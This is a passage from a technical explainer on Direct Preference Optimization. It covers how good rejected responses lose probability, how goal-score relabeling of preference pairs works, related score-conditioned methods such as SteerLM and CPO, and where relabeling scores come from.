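The chosen responses lost probability only when both responses came from the model itself, and this combination gave the best results. They gained the most probability when they came from the dataset and the rejected responses came from the model, but the model got slightly worse. In a smaller version of the model, with 13 billion parameters, the chosen responses again lost probability only with on-policy pairs, which brought the largest improvement, from 32.2% to 37.1%. (These pairs came from the larger model, whose output Yan and colleagues considered similar enough to count as on-policy.) A fall in the probability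 of the chosen responses is therefore a poor guide to whether training helped.

This experiment provides little evidence about how DPO treats good rejected responses, because it contained few of them. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 was given the standard solution and picked the best and worst of eight attempts. Yan and colleagues discarded problems whose attempts were all good or all bad. Most of the rejected solutions were presumably wrong, so it was desirable for DPO to make them less likely.

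In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes through the data, whereas NVIDIA and Yan and colleagues each made only one. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, the rejected ones more sharply, so responses outside the pairs gained probability overall. Cho and colleagues think that responses similar to those in the pairs probably became less probable too. These would include good responses, but they did not measure this.

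They also tested a variant of DPO that limits how much the loss can improve by lowering the rejected response's probability. In a more ordinary training run, DPO raised the small model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 23.0 without preference training to 25.3, and the variant raised it to 27.2. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the variant scored 74.3 and DPO scored 72.7. Lowering the probability of rejected responses without limit therefore seems to make DPO less effective. But each result comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't separate good rejected responses from poor ones, so it doesn't show that unlearning is the cause.

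### Good responses that lost

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical result that applies directly to good rejected responses. One training step raises a response's probability if the response won a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model's current implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response won a smaller share.

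This fits the earlier toy result, in which DPO eliminated any response that never won. The model's predicted win rate for such a response is always above the actual rate of 0%, so every training step makes the response less likely, however good it is.

If the data include every possible pair for the vitamin D example from UltraFeedback, GPT-4's response wins a third of its comparisons, because it beat one of the other responses and lost to two. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the response's predicted share of wins is one half. Training then lowers the response's probability until the predicted share reaches a third. If the dataset includes only one pair for this prompt, what happens to the response's probability depends entirely on which pair it is.

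This result doesn't account for how responses affect one another, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to these effects between responses.

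If a rise in probability can spread from a chosen response to similar ones, a drop can presumably spread from a rejected response too. Responses similar to a good rejected response would often be good themselves. This would explain how the responses in Zhang and colleagues' test could lose probability without being in the training data.

The strongest evidence that a model can lose good answers in general comes from another experiment by Razin and colleagues, who tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and preferred refusals to answers that complied. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and the rejected response was also the kind the researchers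 wanted.

DPO made both models refuse less often. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on requests held out from training. Razin and colleagues then trained on each type of pair separately. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another was enough to make them refuse less. However, training on pairs with no refusals had the same effect, so unlearning good refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

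When trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by a length-corrected CHES score, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. These pairs tended to include those with one refusal and one compliant answer, where the preference is clearest. Adding a loss term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but raised them by less.

It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary helpfulness data. Refusing and complying are opposites, so probability lost by one easily moves to the other. But a question about vitamin D has many good answers, and none of them has a single opposite. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, and suggest that displacement may often be benign there.

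### Losing a text or losing a kind of answer

Most of these studies track the probability of particular texts, but a user cares about what kind of answer the model gives. Let $K$ be the set of all responses of some kind, such as correct explanations that include a worked example. The chance of getting one of them is

$$P(K \mid x) = \sum_{y \in K} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Any single response contributes almost nothing to this sum. If the tokens in a 305-token response have an average log-probability of −0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-66}$, and making it a million times less likely has no noticeable effect. The change in the sum depends on whether all the other responses of the same kind have become less likely too.

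A change in style can lower the probability of many texts without removing any kind of answer. Suppose a model learns to start with a one-sentence summary, and the probability that it starts directly with an explanation drops from 50% to 0.5%. Every old response without a summary becomes 100 times less likely, even if the model gives the same explanations as before after the summary.

The Baichuan experiment shows how much less likely rejected texts can become without the model making fewer mistakes. When the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from the model, the rejected solutions lost 0.0729 in log-probability per token. For a solution of 300 tokens, this adds up to about 22, which makes the text roughly three billion times less likely. If wrong solutions in general had become that much less likely, the model would have solved nearly every problem, but it got full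 marks on the test problems about as often as before.

The same could be true of good responses, so Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't establish that DPO makes a model lose good answers. The refusal experiment avoids this problem by counting what the models do in new responses. A similar count for good rejected responses would show whether DPO has this effect.

One way to do it is to choose prompts that the starting model often answers in either of two good ways, for example by explaining a concept with a definition or with a worked example. The researchers would sample both from the model and keep pairs in which each response scores at least 8 and the score gap is no more than 1. They would then train several copies of the model on datasets that differ only in these pairs:

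- In one dataset, the worked example is always the rejected response.
- In another, the worked example is always the chosen response.
- A third leaves these pairs out.
- A fourth replaces the good worked examples with poor ones, scored 4 or less, and rejects those.

After training, researchers would sample responses to new prompts from each copy of the model. A classifier would count the responses with worked examples, and a judge not used to label the data would score all the responses. The test would need many prompts, because with only one prompt and 200 responses from each of two models, a drop from 40% to 30% in the share with worked examples would be barely distinguishable from chance.

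If worked examples remain as common as in the copy trained without these pairs, DPO has suppressed particular responses but not worked examples in general. If they become rarer but the average score does not fall, the model has lost variety, which some users will miss but which won't show up in a benchmark score. If they become rarer and the average score falls, unlearning has done real harm. The copy trained with poor worked examples would show whether DPO's effect depends on the quality of the examples.

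Benchmark scores can't replace this count, because a model can score equally well with a narrower range of answers. The same limit applies to the scores from an ablation in which Zhang and colleagues left out relabeled pairs built on high-scoring rejected responses. To test relabeling itself, the researchers would train another copy on the relabeled pairs and sample from it at a goal score of 10, the one used for users. If good worked examples appear only at a goal score of 8, the model can still produce them, but users will rarely see one.

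## How are preference pairs relabeled with scores?

In plain DPO, the chosen response is always the one with the higher judge score. Zhang and colleagues instead put a goal score in the prompt and choose the response whose judge score is closer to it. If two responses score 9 and 8, the first is chosen when the goal is 9, and the second when the goal is 8. *Relabeling* turns each preference pair into two, using each response's score as the goal once, and ordinary DPO then trains on both.

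To measure closeness, they define a goal-conditioned reward:

$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge score and $g$ is the goal score. The reward is zero if the response's score equals the goal in the prompt, and negative otherwise. Missing the goal by 1 point gives a reward of −1, and missing it by 3 points gives −9. The penalty is the same above and below the goal, so with a goal of 8, responses scored 9 and 7 both have a reward of −1.

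### One pair, step by step

In the earlier example, $y_1$ scored 9 and $y_2$ scored 8. Relabeling uses each score as a goal. With a goal of 9, $y_1$ has a reward of 0 and $y_2$ a reward of −1, so $y_1$ remains the chosen response. With a goal of 8, the rewards swap, so $y_2$ becomes the chosen response and $y_1$ the rejected one. If the dataset already includes scores, relabeling requires no new responses or grading. A dataset of 60,000 pairs would grow to 120,000.

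Zhang and colleagues add the goal to the prompt as ordinary text. This text describes the model as an assistant that responds while "implicitly achieving the following target score", gives the scale as 1 to 10, and ends with the overall score, which is 9 in one copy of the pair and 8 in the other. For models such as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they put the text in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-It don't support system prompts, so for those models they put it directly before the user's instruction.

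DPO then runs as usual, except that both the trained model and the reference model see the goal. Let $h(g)$ be the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$ in implicit reward when the prompt names the goal $g$. The loss on the two relabeled pairs is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(h(9)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-h(8)\big)$$

At the start of training, both leads are zero and the loss is 1.39. Training then increases $h(9)$ and decreases $h(8)$. The loss falls to 0.25 once $y_1$ leads by 2 under goal 9 and $y_2$ leads by 2 under goal 8. Zhang and colleagues use the same settings as for plain DPO, including batches of 256 pairs, so one pass through the doubled data takes twice as many steps.

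When the finished model answers users, the prompt is the same except that it always names a goal of 10.

In the ideal case, according to Zhang and colleagues, the model always gives $y_1$ when the goal is a score of 9 and $y_2$ when it is 8. Plain DPO would have eliminated $y_2$ from the model's responses.

Relabeling also helps when a poor response wins its pair. In the earlier example, responses scored 9 and 1 each beat a response scored 0, and plain DPO raised both winners by the same factor. After relabeling, the response scored 9 wins under goal 9, and the response scored 1 wins only under goal 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ideal model gives the response scored 9 every time under goal 9. The loss alone doesn't guarantee this, because no pair with a goal of 9 includes the response scored 1. But if the model has a separate parameter for each combination of response and goal,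 training does lead to this result. Under goal 9, it raises the parameter for the response scored 9 and doesn't change the one for the response scored 1, so the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing.

### Why the model has to use the goal score

Suppose training made the model favor $y_1$ by the same amount whatever goal the prompt named. Both leads would then equal a single number $h$, and the loss would be

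$$\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h) - \log\sigma(-h)$$

This is the loss for an evenly split vote, so it is lowest when the lead is zero. A lead of 2 for $y_1$ under both goals would increase the loss from 1.39 to 2.25. Any change from zero that ignores the goal raises the loss on one relabeled pair by more than it lowers the loss on the other.

The same is true when the model does use the goal. Split the two leads into an average $m$ and a goal-dependent part $d$, so that $h(9) = m + d$ and $h(8) = m - d$. The loss becomes

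$$\ell = \log\big(1+e^{-(m+d)}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{\,m-d}\big)$$

For any value of $d$, this loss is lowest at $m = 0$, and increasing $d$ always lowers it. Training on the pair therefore widens the difference between the model's behavior under goal 9 and under goal 8, and pulls any general preference for either response back to where it started.

Relabeling changes what the model learns from the dataset as a whole. If the better response in most pairs ends with a short summary, plain DPO trains the model to write summaries. Relabeled data train it to write them when the goal is high and leave them out when the goal is low. For goals in between, the training signal is mixed. Suppose one pair has responses scored 6 and 4, another has responses scored 8 and 6, and only the higher-scored response in each pair has a summary. Under goal 6, the response scored 6 is preferred in both pairs, so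 the preferred response has the summary in the first pair but not in the second.

The cancellation has two limits. First, it applies only to changes from the reference model, which is also given the goal score and may already write less carefully when that score is 3. Second, it applies only to one response's lead over the other, so relabeling doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. Relabeled training under goal 8 raises the probability of $y_2$ relative to $y_1$, but the probability of $y_2$ itself can still fall.

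Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that uses only the chosen response's score as a goal and leaves out the reversed pairs, so the dataset stays the same size. Without reversed pairs to cancel the original ones, a model could ignore the goal and lower the loss exactly as it would in plain DPO. The rejected response $y_2$ would appear with only one goal and lose under it. By construction, the variant can't protect a good rejected response, although the model still gets information about how good each chosen response was.

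### A gap of 1 and a gap of 8

If a judge scores both responses 8, the two relabeled pairs have identical prompts and opposite orders, so their effects cancel at the start of training. If training on other pairs later makes the model favor one of the responses, these two pairs push it back toward favoring neither. Plain DPO can't represent a tie. If someone breaks the tie at random to form a pair, DPO pushes the loser down as hard as any other rejected response.

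Once the scores differ at all, however, the labels are as one-sided as before. Under goal 9, the losing response has a reward of −1 in a pair scored 9 and 8, and −64 in a pair scored 9 and 1. In their theoretical analysis, Zhang and colleagues put the goal-conditioned reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts that raters will disagree when the winner leads by 1 and almost all agree when it leads by 64. But relabeling records only which response won, so the loss has the same form for both pairs, and no finite lead minimizes it. Label smoothing makes the best lead finite, but it is still the same for both pairs.

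The score gap can still matter indirectly, because it is also the distance between the two goals in the prompts. It may be easier to train a model to write differently for a 9 and a 1 than for a 9 and an 8. Suppose the lead of the better response rises by 0.5 for each point of goal score and is zero halfway between the two judge scores. The leads would be 0.25 and −0.25 for the pair scored 9 and 8, and 2 and −2 for the pair scored 9 and 1. The loss doesn't require the model to respond to the goal this smoothly, but a model that did would separate the near-tied pair much less.

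Relabeling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If $y_2$ is really the better response, both relabeled pairs are wrong. They teach the model a false difference between an 8 and a 9, rather than the general preference for the worse response that plain DPO would create.

### What happens to a good response at a goal of 10

Users only ever get responses written for a goal of 10, and neither relabeled pair in the example has that goal. The goal-conditioned reward is defined for every goal, however, so we can work out which response it favors:

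| Goal score | Reward of $y_1$ (scored 9) | Reward of $y_2$ (scored 8) | Preferred response | Pair in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | 0 | $y_2$ | Yes |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | $y_1$ | Yes |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | $y_1$ | No |

At a goal of 10, $y_1$ is ahead by 3, compared with 1 at a goal of 9. The general formula shows why:

$$R(x,y_1,g) - R(x,y_2,g) = 2\,(r_1 - r_2)\Big(g - \frac{r_1+r_2}{2}\Big)$$

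where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the judge scores. The advantage of the higher-scored response grows steadily as the goal rises above the midpoint of the two scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, $y_1$ would be preferred 95% of the time at a goal of 10, up from 73% at a goal of 9. And in the exact solution with $\beta = 0.01$, the odds in favor of $y_1$ would be multiplied by about $10^{130}$ at a goal of 10, compared with $10^{43}$ at a goal of 9. The method's own target therefore suppresses the response scored 8 most strongly in the setting that users see.

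The effect of this training pair on the probability of $y_2$ under a goal of 10 depends on how the model generalizes, but the probability wouldn't rise in any of these three cases. If the model learned a separate behavior for each goal, the probability would stay the same as in the reference model. If the model treated a 10 much like a 9, the probability would fall relative to $y_1$. If the model continued the trend from 8 to 9, the probability would fall further.

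Some other pairs do have a goal of 10 because one of their responses scored 10. That response is the chosen one, unless both scored 10. If the other response scored 9, it is rejected under the same prompt that users get, and the loss lowers its probability without limit, as in plain DPO.

Relabeling protects a good rejected response only when the goal in the prompt is at or near that response's score. Training raises the probability of the response scored 8 relative to $y_1$ under goal 8 and lowers it under goal 9, and nothing in the data keeps it from falling under goal 10. This follows from the definitions of the reward and the pairs, but Zhang and colleagues do not report an experiment that shows it.

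Suppressing a response scored 8 when the goal is 10 need not be a defect, since a developer who asks for a 10 presumably doesn't want an 8. Relabeling might preserve the model's ability to write whatever made that response good, if the model can use that ability for higher goals. Zhang and colleagues argue in their conference slides that features learned at goals of 8 and 9 help the model generalize to 10, but the relabeled pairs alone can't establish this.

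Their theorem leaves this gap open. It shows that the trained model's shortfall at the top goal, compared with an optimal model, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of relabeled pairs $N$ grows. But it covers a version of the algorithm with an extra loss term, which raises the probability of responses from a separately fine-tuned model under goal 10. They suggest fine-tuning on the chosen responses as the simplest way to get that model. In our example, the term would then raise the probability of $y_1$ under goal 10, but not that of $y_2$. The theorem also assumes that the data contain enough information about which responses are better at the top goal. If rewards at a goal of 10 could differ freely from those at 8 and 9, a dataset without any 10s would not meet that assumption.

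### Older methods that put the score in the input

The idea of changing the goal to fit the result comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Suppose a robot earns a reward only if it pushes a block to a marked spot. Most early attempts fail, so the robot learns nothing from them. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight experience replay* for such problems. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), the method sometimes replaces a stored attempt's original goal with one the agent did reach and recalculates the reward. If the block ended up 10 centimeters to the left, the attempt becomes a successful push to that place. *GCHR* (2025) notes that relabeled attempts earn a positive reward by construction, so the agent can learn from them even when it never reached the original goal. Relabeling a preference pair does the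 same for $y_2$, which misses a goal of 9 but meets a goal of 8 exactly.

The goal can also be an amount of reward. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues trained agents to follow commands to earn a given total reward within a given number of steps. They used each past episode as an example of obeying a command for the reward it had earned, which let them train the agents with ordinary supervised learning. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their model takes a desired total reward, along with past states and actions, and outputs the next action. On Atari games and other tasks, it matched or beat leading methods for learning from fixed data. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that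 one gets the best action from an upside-down agent by setting the input reward to the maximum. Setting a language model's goal to 10 does the same thing.

Srivastava and colleagues were more cautious about asking for the maximum. During training, they asked for rewards between the average of the agent's best episodes and one standard deviation above it, and during evaluation they asked only for the average. They also added the new episodes from training to the agent's data, labeled with the rewards it had actually earned. Relabeling a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't add new responses with their actual scores, so if the model's responses to a goal of 10 would score only 7, nothing in its training corrects that.

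Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA brought score-conditioned training to general conversation with language models. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from human ratings of responses on seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 9. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the ratings of a response.
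2. Use it to rate the responses in several datasets.
3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each response, given the prompt and the response's ratings.
4. Sample new responses with quality set to 9, have the prediction model rate them, and fine-tune again on these responses with the ratings they received.

The last step of SteerLM's training adds a check that relabeled preference pairs lack, because a response written for a 9 but rated 6 goes back into training as a 6. SteerLM evaluated the finished model with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and everything else set to 0.

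### What DPO adds to a score in the prompt

SteerLM trains by likelihood, meaning that it raises the probability of each response given its ratings, and it makes no comparisons. With a single quality score, its loss on our example would be

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,9) - \log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,8)$$

A model that ignored the scores could still lower this loss a lot by making both responses more likely, whichever score the prompt named. If a 305-token response starts with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, it contributes about 150 to the loss, mostly from its subject and wording. Once the model has narrowed the choice to these two responses, knowing which score belongs to which lowers the loss by only another 0.69 per response. With relabeled preference pairs, any change that is the same under both goal scores cancels, so the model can lower the loss only by using the goal score.

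NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes a related weakness in the original SteerLM, which doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested ratings. Its successor, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses and adds a training loss that moves the model toward those that fit those ratings better.

The closest predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' method is *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), which also combines scores in the prompt with DPO. Its goal was to let users choose between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which can conflict. Guo, Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on responses with scores in the prompt, much as in SteerLM. Then they applied DPO to pairs ranked by how well each response matched the requested scores. For an attribute that the prompt controls, their reward is minus the absolute difference between the requested and actual scores, times a weight.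 With a single attribute, this ranks any two responses in the same order as Zhang and colleagues' squared difference.

The results suggest that the comparisons help. When the prompt asked for the highest helpfulness, the model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench after fine-tuning and 7.11 after the DPO stage. Extra preference training alone doesn't seem to explain this gain, because another fine-tuned model's score fell from 6.53 to 5.99 after plain DPO on the same data. When the prompt asked for the highest harmlessness, the score on a test that tries to provoke harmful answers rose from 5.18 to 7.30 after the DPO stage. GPT-4 graded all of these responses.

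Zhang and colleagues simplify this method by skipping the separate fine-tuning stage and taking both goals from the pair's own scores. They aim to repair DPO rather than give users a choice of attributes. They note that earlier theory for goal-conditioned supervised learning usually guaranteed only local improvements, or progress on a lower bound of performance, whereas their theorem concerns convergence to the best model.

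Replacing likelihood with comparisons also has a drawback. When the prompt asks for an 8, SteerLM's loss directly raises the probability of the response scored 8, whereas relabeled DPO only raises it relative to the response scored 9. If both responses became a thousand times less likely under goal 8, SteerLM's loss would rise by 6.9 for each response it trained on at that goal, while the DPO loss would stay the same.

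## Where do the scores come from if the data record only which response won?

Relabeling needs a score for each response, and many preference datasets have none. There are three ways to get them: ask a language model to grade the responses, score them with a separate reward model, or train a model on the pairs with DPO and use its implicit rewards. Zhang and colleagues tried all three, but never on the same model and responses.

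### Grades from a language model

For UltraFeedback, the scores are the overall scores that GPT-4 gave each response. The instructions to a judge like GPT-4 can define the scale, so an 8 should mean roughly the same on every prompt. But grading responses one at a time is harder than comparing them.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 tasks. Each task had four responses in different styles, and prompts that each called for one of those styles. Qwen3-235B put the fitting response ahead in 69.8% of pairwise comparisons when it ranked all four responses together, and in 58.1% when it scored each separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 67.8% to 52.5%. Some of the drop is due to ties, which count as errors. Separate scores were more stable, though. Qwen3-235B ordered the four responses the same way for three wordings of a prompt in 40% of cases when it scored them separately, and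 in 16% when it ranked them together.

These tasks test whether a response fits a requested style, so the percentages don't apply to UltraFeedback. But they suggest that a judge scoring responses separately often misses differences it would notice when comparing them side by side. Relabeled pairs with tied scores cancel out, so the model learns nothing from them.

### Scores from a reward model

A reward model usually takes less compute to run than a large language model, which matters when developers keep sampling new responses. Zhang and colleagues used two reward models, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), to score responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 19,800 UltraFeedback prompts. For each reward model, they trained with plain DPO and with the variant that uses only the chosen response's score as a goal. They report full relabeling, which adds the reversed pairs, only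 for PairRM.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares each response with one from a baseline model. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for response length. Before training, Llama's win rate was 22.92%.

| Training data | PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preference pairs | 41.76 | 42.32 |
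| Chosen scores only | 44.72 | 48.73 |
| Full relabeling | 48.20 | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reversed pairs are necessary with a noisy judge such as PairRM, but that the scores of the chosen responses are enough with an accurate one such as ArmoRM. They argue that a response rejected by a noisy judge may be good, and that unlearning it can make the model worse. This argument is partly convincing, because the reversed pairs cancel any general push toward a wrongly chosen response.

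But the results for plain DPO don't fit this explanation well. If PairRM's mistakes did a lot of harm by making the model unlearn good responses, plain DPO should have done much better with ArmoRM. Its win rate was only 0.56 points higher, and without the length correction it was 3 points lower. Even with an accurate judge, a response that deserves an 8 still loses to one that deserves a 9. (Near-tied pairs were probably less common here, since each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses.)

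Without a full-relabeling run for ArmoRM, nobody can tell whether the reversed pairs would have improved on 48.73. With PairRM, some of the 3.48 points that the reversed pairs added could come from extra training, because full relabeling doubles the number of steps per pass. The two reward models also differ in size and design, not only accuracy. A cleaner test would corrupt a known share of one reward model's scores and compare all three kinds of training data at the same number of steps.

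A reward model can also give a response more than one score. ArmoRM rates separate attributes, and Zhang and colleagues put five of them in the prompt, including honesty, helpfulness and complexity. The length-controlled win rate rose to 56.57, so the details in the goal seem to matter as well as the overall score.

### What an 8 means on another prompt

A reward model's raw scores may not run from 1 to 10, so Zhang and colleagues applied a linear transformation to put them on that scale. If the raw scores ran from −4 to 5, for example, adding 5 to each would be enough.

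This sets the units, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Most reward models learn from pairs, and their loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves that difference unchanged:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

No amount of pairwise data can therefore determine $c(x)$. Suppose the responses to one prompt deserve a 9 and an 8, and those to another deserve a 3 and a 2. With enough votes, we could infer that the gap is 1 in both cases, because the better response wins 73% of the time. But a reward model that gave 1 and 0 on both prompts would fit the votes just as well as the true scores, even though the loser on the first prompt is much better than the winner on the second.

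Plain DPO doesn't need that information, but relabeling does, because a goal of 8 is only meaningful if it stands for similar quality on different prompts. If the reward model's constant for the first prompt were 6 points too low, that prompt's two good responses would be trained under goals of 3 and 2, alongside the poor responses from the second prompt. Each response would still win under its own score, so the labels within the pairs wouldn't change, but the model would learn the wrong meaning for a goal of 3.

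An absolute score, such as 8, therefore has to come from a convention outside the pairs. One option is a written grading scale. Another is to train the reward model on numerical ratings, as in SteerLM, so that it learns the raters' scale. A third is to assign zero to a reference response for each prompt and score the other responses relative to it, but then a score depends on how good the reference response is.

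In practice, reward models trained on pairs may develop a partly shared scale anyway. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses from each of five language models for each of 4,000 prompts. They averaged the reward model's scores for each prompt and language model, and tried to predict these averages from the prompt alone. This would be very hard if the constants were random. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on new prompts, depending on the language model.

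Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models settle on a single scale because they train on many prompts with only a few responses each, which makes a shared scale useful for generalizing. A scale can be predictable without being correct. If a reward model added 2 points to every answer about code, the averages would be easier to predict, but an 8 for code would indicate a worse answer than an 8 for an essay.

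The choice of scale seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues converted UltraFeedback's 1-to-10 scores to a 1-to-5 scale and a 1-to-100 scale, where an 8 becomes 78 and a 9 becomes 89, and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on all three versions. The length-controlled win rate was 29.85 with the 1-to-5 scale, 31.17 with the original scale and 31.81 with the 1-to-100 scale. They suggest that a finer scale might improve results further, but the 0.64-point gain over the original scale is weak evidence without error margins.

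All three versions rank the responses identically, so the experiment tests only how the model handles the numbers as text. It doesn't test the effect of the constant $c(x)$, because every prompt's scores went through the same conversion. One could test that by shifting each prompt's scores by a different random amount and measuring how much of the improvement remained.

### Scores from the DPO model itself

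The third source needs only the pairs. After training Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, Zhang and colleagues computed the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the original one. The whole procedure has two rounds:

1. Train the original model on the plain pairs with DPO.
2. Compute both responses' implicit rewards, relabel the pairs with them, and train the original model again on the relabeled pairs.

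The second round starts from the original Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so the first-round model supplies only the scores. The table compares the results with those obtained with GPT-4's scores. Arena-Hard is another benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, and its tasks require more complex reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.93 | 24.3 |
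| After plain DPO | 21.46 | 21.9 |
| After relabeling with GPT-4's scores | 31.17 | 30.1 |
| After relabeling with implicit rewards | 32.61 | 28.3 |

Implicit rewards did slightly better than GPT-4's scores on AlpacaEval and slightly worse on Arena-Hard. Because the comparison used one model and gave no error margins, the two are best treated as about equal. Both did far better than plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that plain DPO doesn't get everything it could from the data, and that relabeling works without a judge. But GPT-4's scores had already decided which response won each pair, so the experiment still depended on GPT-4's judgment even when the relabeling didn't use its scores. Repeating the experiment on pairs labeled by people would make the second conclusion more convincing.

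The implicit rewards did surprisingly well, given that the first round's only information about the quality of the responses was which one won. This may be because the first round averages out some of GPT-4's inconsistencies. Relabeling makes each response the winner under its own score, so the second round doesn't use the original labels directly. If the first-round model gives a higher implicit reward to the response that GPT-4 rejected, because similar responses won in many other pairs, the relabeled data match the implicit reward rather than GPT-4's label.

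The score gaps are informative only because the first round doesn't fit its data perfectly. With the label smoothing that Zhang and colleagues report for this model, a perfect fit would give every chosen response the same lead over the rejected one. The useful differences arise because some pairs are easier for the model to fit than others.

It is also unclear how implicit rewards become the goals used in prompts. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising the log-probability of each token in a 305-token response by 0.1 gives an implicit reward of only about 0.3. Raw implicit rewards would therefore mostly be close to zero, whereas the goals in the usual prompt range from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues describe a conversion to this range for reward-model scores, but not for implicit rewards.

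### A good response with a low implicit reward

The method is circular. If the first round lowered the probability of a good response because it was rejected, that response has a low implicit reward, and the second round treats it as poor.

If the first round leaves the responses that GPT-4 scored 9 and 8 with implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.5, a linear conversion from the range −1 to 1 onto the scale from 1 to 10 gives them scores of about 7 and 3. In the second round, the model learns to produce the good rejected response when the goal is 3. It may still be able to write that response, but the goal is always set to 10 for users, and the response is now grouped with much worse ones. Relabeling with GPT-4's scores would at least have kept it at 8.

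A perfect first round wouldn't solve this, because the implicit reward leaves out $\beta\log Z(x)$, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt and that nobody can compute exactly. *GIFT* (2025) points out that DPO therefore can't learn from a single rated response and needs pairs.

Leaving out this term can give winners with different true rewards the same target. Let $\beta = 1$ and suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference model gives equally often. If the true rewards are 9 and 8, the ideal model gives the better response 73% of the time, up from 50%. The implicit rewards are then $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$. If the true rewards are 3 and 2, the ideal model has the same probabilities, so the implicit rewards are again 0.38 and −0.62.

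Implicit rewards thus score each response relative to what the reference model would usually write for that prompt, which brings back the problem of poor responses that win. Yet the model trained on data relabeled with implicit rewards did about as well as the one trained with GPT-4's scores, which suggests that absolute quality may not be what makes relabeling work. Relative scores could even help, because GPT-4 probably gives 10s most often on easy prompts, whereas with relative scores, hard prompts also supply examples for the highest goals. In practice, implicit rewards may also reflect some absolute quality, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

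The implicit reward also depends on length, because it sums the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in a response. If DPO lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.01$ a 100-token response gets an implicit reward of −0.1 and a 600-token response gets −0.6. The longer response scores lower even though each token changed by the same amount, so a goal based on implicit rewards may partly specify a length.

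One missing experiment, in which every chosen response gets a score of 10 and every rejected response a score of 1, would help to separate these explanations. Under a goal of 10, the training pairs would be exactly those of plain DPO, so good rejected responses would have no more protection. If the model still improved by about 10 points, the particular scores would matter little, and the improvement would have to come from something else, such as the reversed pairs or the longer training.

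### How well implicit rewards rank new responses

In the two-round procedure, the first-round model scores only responses it trained on. Developers may also want to score new responses, and a model that ranks those well has generalized beyond its training labels.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit rewards with separately trained reward models, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the trained reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the trained reward model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of shift in the data, the accuracy of implicit rewards fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

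The difference also affected the models trained on these scores. Lin and colleagues started with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that reached a length-controlled win rate of 10.09 after ordinary DPO, then ran two more rounds of DPO on new responses. The win rate rose to 13.86 when a trained reward model labeled the responses, but only to 11.13 with implicit rewards. So implicit rewards can improve a model, but they label new responses less well than a trained reward model does.

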